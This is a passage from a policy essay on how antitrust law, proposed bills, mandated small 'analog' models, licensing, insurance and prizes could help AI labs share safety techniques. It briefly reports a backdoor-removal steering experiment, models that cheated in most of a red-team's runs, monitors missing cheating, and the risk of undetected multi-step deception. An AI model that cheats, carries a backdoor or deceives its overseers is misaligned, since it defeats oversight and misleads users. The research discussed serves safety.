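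Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* describes how uncertainty about antitrust law discourages even harmless contacts between labs. The legality of a conversation can depend on its details, so a researcher who wants to call a counterpart at another lab has to wait for a lawyer, and may not bother. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. A company can still ask either agency for its opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months.

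The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. Antitrust law doesn't prevent all sharing, since by November OpenAI was telling other labs what it had learned about distillers. Labs may also find the law a convenient excuse for not helping a rival. Just Security accepts that rivalry plays some part, but it recommends a bill on which its authors' institute gave advice.

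#### The cybersecurity exemption

Congress dealt with this problem in cybersecurity through the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats, and help each other respond, without breaking antitrust law. The Act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). A longer renewal stalled in the Senate because Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insisted on adding a provision about speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). By November, banks, utilities and other industries wanted Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend the protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense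 authorization*, 2026).

If the Act lapsed, companies would be more cautious about sharing information on hackers, including hackers who use AI. Sharing of safety techniques would be less affected, because the Act deals with ordinary cybersecurity and gives little protection to labs that want to compare ways of stopping a model from deceiving its users.

#### A new exemption for AI

A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would fill that gap. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced it in July, and the House has a companion bill. It would protect companies that share information or assistance to reduce certain serious risks, including distillation by hostile states, help with weapons, and AI that people can no longer control. It would also let companies agree to delay or limit AI development to reduce these risks if they notify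 the Justice Department first.

Under the bill's safeguards, a company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of its action had another purpose. A company that received information would need internal controls to limit other uses of it. These conditions work well for a list of jailbreaks but less well for a technique like RLHF, which a lab would also want because it makes a chatbot more useful.

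The part of the bill on coordinated delays is much more controversial. In September the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration later dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

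Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow AI down. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Dario Amodei's remark that coordinating the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, but several wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already gives labs more room to coordinate on safety than the debate suggests.

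These objections are strong against agreements to delay, which can keep prices high and protect the companies involved, but much weaker against sharing a safety technique, which doesn't limit what anyone may sell. Congress could therefore pass the part of the bill on sharing information and decide on coordinated delay separately. The agencies could act sooner by publishing a statement like the one they issued on cybersecurity in 2014. That would reassure a lab's lawyers about government enforcement, but not about private lawsuits.

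### Small models for outside researchers

Cooperation between labs doesn't help university researchers who want to develop safety techniques for models they can't examine. To help them, Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, propose a law requiring every lab that releases a frontier model to also release a much smaller version, called an analog model. All four authors work at the AI company Martian.

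The lab would train the analog on the same data as the large model, give it a similar design, and then distil the large model into it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model. Within one to three months of launching the large model, the lab would publish the analog's weights, a description of its training data, and the scripts or equivalent instructions for making it. Almost anyone could use the analog. Researchers could then look for flaws and test remedies on it, and the lab could apply what they found to the large model.

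#### Whether findings transfer to larger models

The proposal depends on whether a fix for a small model also works on a large one. Narmeen Oozeer, who co-wrote the proposal, led an experiment on this. The team used a 0.5-billion-parameter model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. They found a steering vector, an adjustment to the model's internal signals, that almost always prevented the misbehaviour. They then trained a small network to translate the vector for larger models.

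The translated vector reduced the misbehaviour from nearly 100% to below 5% in two larger models, one three times the size and the other six times the size and of a different design. Vectors made directly for the larger models did at most two percentage points better. The method also worked fairly well on other behaviours, including flattery and refusals.

In a separate study, Lee and colleagues moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion, where the vectors had much the same effect. They also found that models with 1 to 70 billion parameters represent words in similar ways, which helps explain why the vectors transfer.

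These results are encouraging, but the larger model in these tests was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas a frontier model would have 20 to 200 times as many parameters as its analog. A small model may also lack the behaviour that matters most. If only the large model can plan a deception over many steps, tests on the analog will find nothing and could be falsely reassuring. Upadhyay and colleagues accept that large models may behave in ways their analogs don't, and want more research on this. Translating a steering vector also requires access to both models' internals, so only the lab could check that a remedy worked.

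Analogs could still help researchers study how a lab's data and training shape a model's behaviour. Researchers already do a great deal with open-weight models, but those may differ from the closed models that most customers use. An analog would be more like the closed models.

#### Cost and copying

Money is not the main difficulty. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that an analog with 8 billion parameters would cost $92,759, or about 0.1% of the cost of training a frontier model. Larger analogs would cost more, and a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need an analog with between 14 billion and 140 billion.

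A more serious problem is that the size limit may not keep an analog weak. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, so the 32-billion-parameter student that came close to it in a mathematics competition would just fit under the 5% limit. A follower could download such an analog, train it further and collect unlimited answers from it. Releasing it would therefore give away some of what the lab protects by hiding its reasoning traces.

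The proposal would also reveal designs. An analog of OpenAI's Astra would let outsiders measure how much reasoning its design keeps out of the written trace, but it would also show that design to rivals.

Upadhyay and colleagues compare their proposal to the rules for generic drugs, under which companies disclose information that helps others make the same medicine. But a drug company usually has years of patent protection first, while a lab would have three months at most. Capping the analog's capabilities would work better than capping its size. An analog no more capable than the best open-weight models already available would help followers much less, while still giving researchers a close relative of the frontier model to study.

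### Requiring labs to share the techniques themselves

Another developer can see the results of a lab's training in an analog model, but would still have to work out much of how the lab made it safe. The disclosure rules in California and the EU don't require that much detail either, since they mainly make companies describe their precautions.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests making frontier developers share the cost of research. The law would require them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that they owned together. An insurer that pays for accidents at every lab gains when any lab becomes safer, so it has reason to fund safety research and spread the results. In the example above, it would spend $50 million to avoid $100 million in losses.

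American car insurers already fund a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes and develops safer technology. According to the paper, however, such cooperation between insurers is unusual, and an insurer would probably pay for improvements to its customers' existing AI models but not for speculative research into entirely new ways of building AI.

A law could go further and require a lab to license a technique to its rivals for a fee. The American Clean Air Act has contained a similar rule since 1970. At the Attorney General's request, a court can order a patent owner to license the patent on reasonable terms if another company needs it to meet certain pollution limits and has no reasonable alternative. The court can do this only if refusing a license might substantially reduce competition.

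An AI law modeled on the Clean Air Act's patent provision would first set a safety standard, such as a maximum rate at which a model may help with test requests about biological weapons. Any technique a developer needed to meet that standard would count as a safety technique, so officials wouldn't have to agree on a general definition. The law would be harder to apply than the Clean Air Act provision, because patents are already public, while many AI techniques are secret and depend on practical know-how. A lab sharing its technique might have to lend staff as well as hand over documents.

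| Scheme | Who must share | What they share | Who receives it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analog models | Labs that release frontier models | A small distilled model, with instructions for making it | Everyone | Existing export control and AI regulators |
| Compulsory insurance | Frontier developers | The cost and results of the insurer's research | The insured developers | The government and the insurer |
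| Compulsory licence, on the Clean Air Act model | A lab whose technique others need | The technique and help in using it | Developers that have to meet the standard | A regulator and the courts |

### Techniques that also make models more capable

A law requiring labs to share safety techniques could also spread capabilities. RLHF made models safer but also better at following instructions, and a method that stops a model from making mistakes on long tasks would help both hospitals and hackers. A lab that had to share all its safety techniques might also label a valuable one as capability research to keep it secret.

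A regulator could test whether a safety technique also makes models more capable. It could ask the lab to train two small versions of a model, one with the technique and one without, and compare them on programming, science and hacking. If the technique barely changed the scores, rivals would gain little from it except safety. If it raised them a lot, the regulator could let the lab keep it secret. The test would only partly solve the problem, because it would miss techniques that make only large models more capable.

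The objection applies least to techniques that only prevent harm, but labs have little commercial reason to hide those. Labs may still fail to share them because publishing takes staff time or a lawyer advises against it. A duty to publish would help in those cases, but not with research that nobody has funded, which may be the larger problem.

### Paying for research that others can use

Forcing labs to share could make that problem worse. Toner told the Senate that forcing American companies to disclose information that damages their competitiveness would be a bad approach. In the earlier example, suppose the new technique would also bring the lab $35 million in extra sales, as long as no rival had it. The lab would develop it and keep it to itself. If the law made the lab share the technique for free, the extra sales would disappear, and the lab might not develop it at all.

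| Rule | Accidents avoided at the lab | Value of safer rivals | Extra sales | Licence fees | Total gain | Worth $50 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | $20m | – | $35m | – | $55m | Yes |
| Compulsory sharing, free | $20m | $20m | – | – | $40m | No |
| Compulsory sharing, $5m from each rival | $20m | $20m | – | $20m | $60m | Yes |

A modest fee would restore the lab's incentive to do the research. Each rival would still gain if it paid $5 million for a technique that saves it $20 million. Setting the fee would be difficult, because the lab would exaggerate its costs and the rivals would understate the benefits. A small developer might also be unable to afford the technique unless it were charged less.

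With a prize, nobody would have to pay to use the technique. In the example, the lab gains $40 million even when it shares for free, so a prize of just over $10 million would be enough if the research were certain to succeed. If it had only an even chance of success, the prize would have to exceed $60 million. Prizes therefore suit problems with a clear target and a good chance of success. For instance, a government agency could reward the first developer to publish a method that halves how often monitors miss cheating, and check the result with secret tests. Otherwise, the winning method might work only on the examples used to develop it.

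Public funding suits early research, where nobody can say in advance what a solution would look like. Grants pay researchers whether or not an idea works, and funders can require them to publish. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers public grants essential for this reason. Grants would achieve more if researchers could work with frontier models, through supervised access at a lab or a suitably limited analog. Of these options, public funding weakens labs' own incentives the least, though a lab might cut a project if it expected the government to pay for similar work.

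### Developers that ignore what they receive

A careless developer might ignore a shared safety technique. Many of the methods for training models to refuse dangerous requests are already public, yet GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks in SaferAI's test. Its developer may have lacked practical know-how, or may simply have given refusals a low priority. Sharing doesn't guarantee safer models among American companies either. Google is a member of the Frontier Model Forum and SpaceXAI isn't, but each has a model that cheated in more than half of Gray Swan's runs.

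Safety techniques can also cost money to use. A filter that checks every answer uses computing power and sometimes blocks an honest customer. A developer that wants to attract customers who dislike refusals may leave out a technique even if it could get it for free. If techniques were shared, developers could no longer use difficulty as an excuse, but they would still have these reasons to skip safety measures.

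A duty to share safety techniques would do more if AI developers also had to meet a safety standard. The Clean Air Act makes companies license technology because others have to reduce their pollution. If developers had to pass a safety test before release, a careless one would have a reason to look for techniques that work, and the duty to share would stop leading labs from using secrecy to keep smaller rivals from complying.

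An American law could apply such a test to American companies, and perhaps to foreign models sold in the United States. It could not stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights in China. But Moonshot removed some hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training without any American law requiring it. A developer willing to do that might use a better technique if one were public, but it would not receive one shared only among the Forum's six members.
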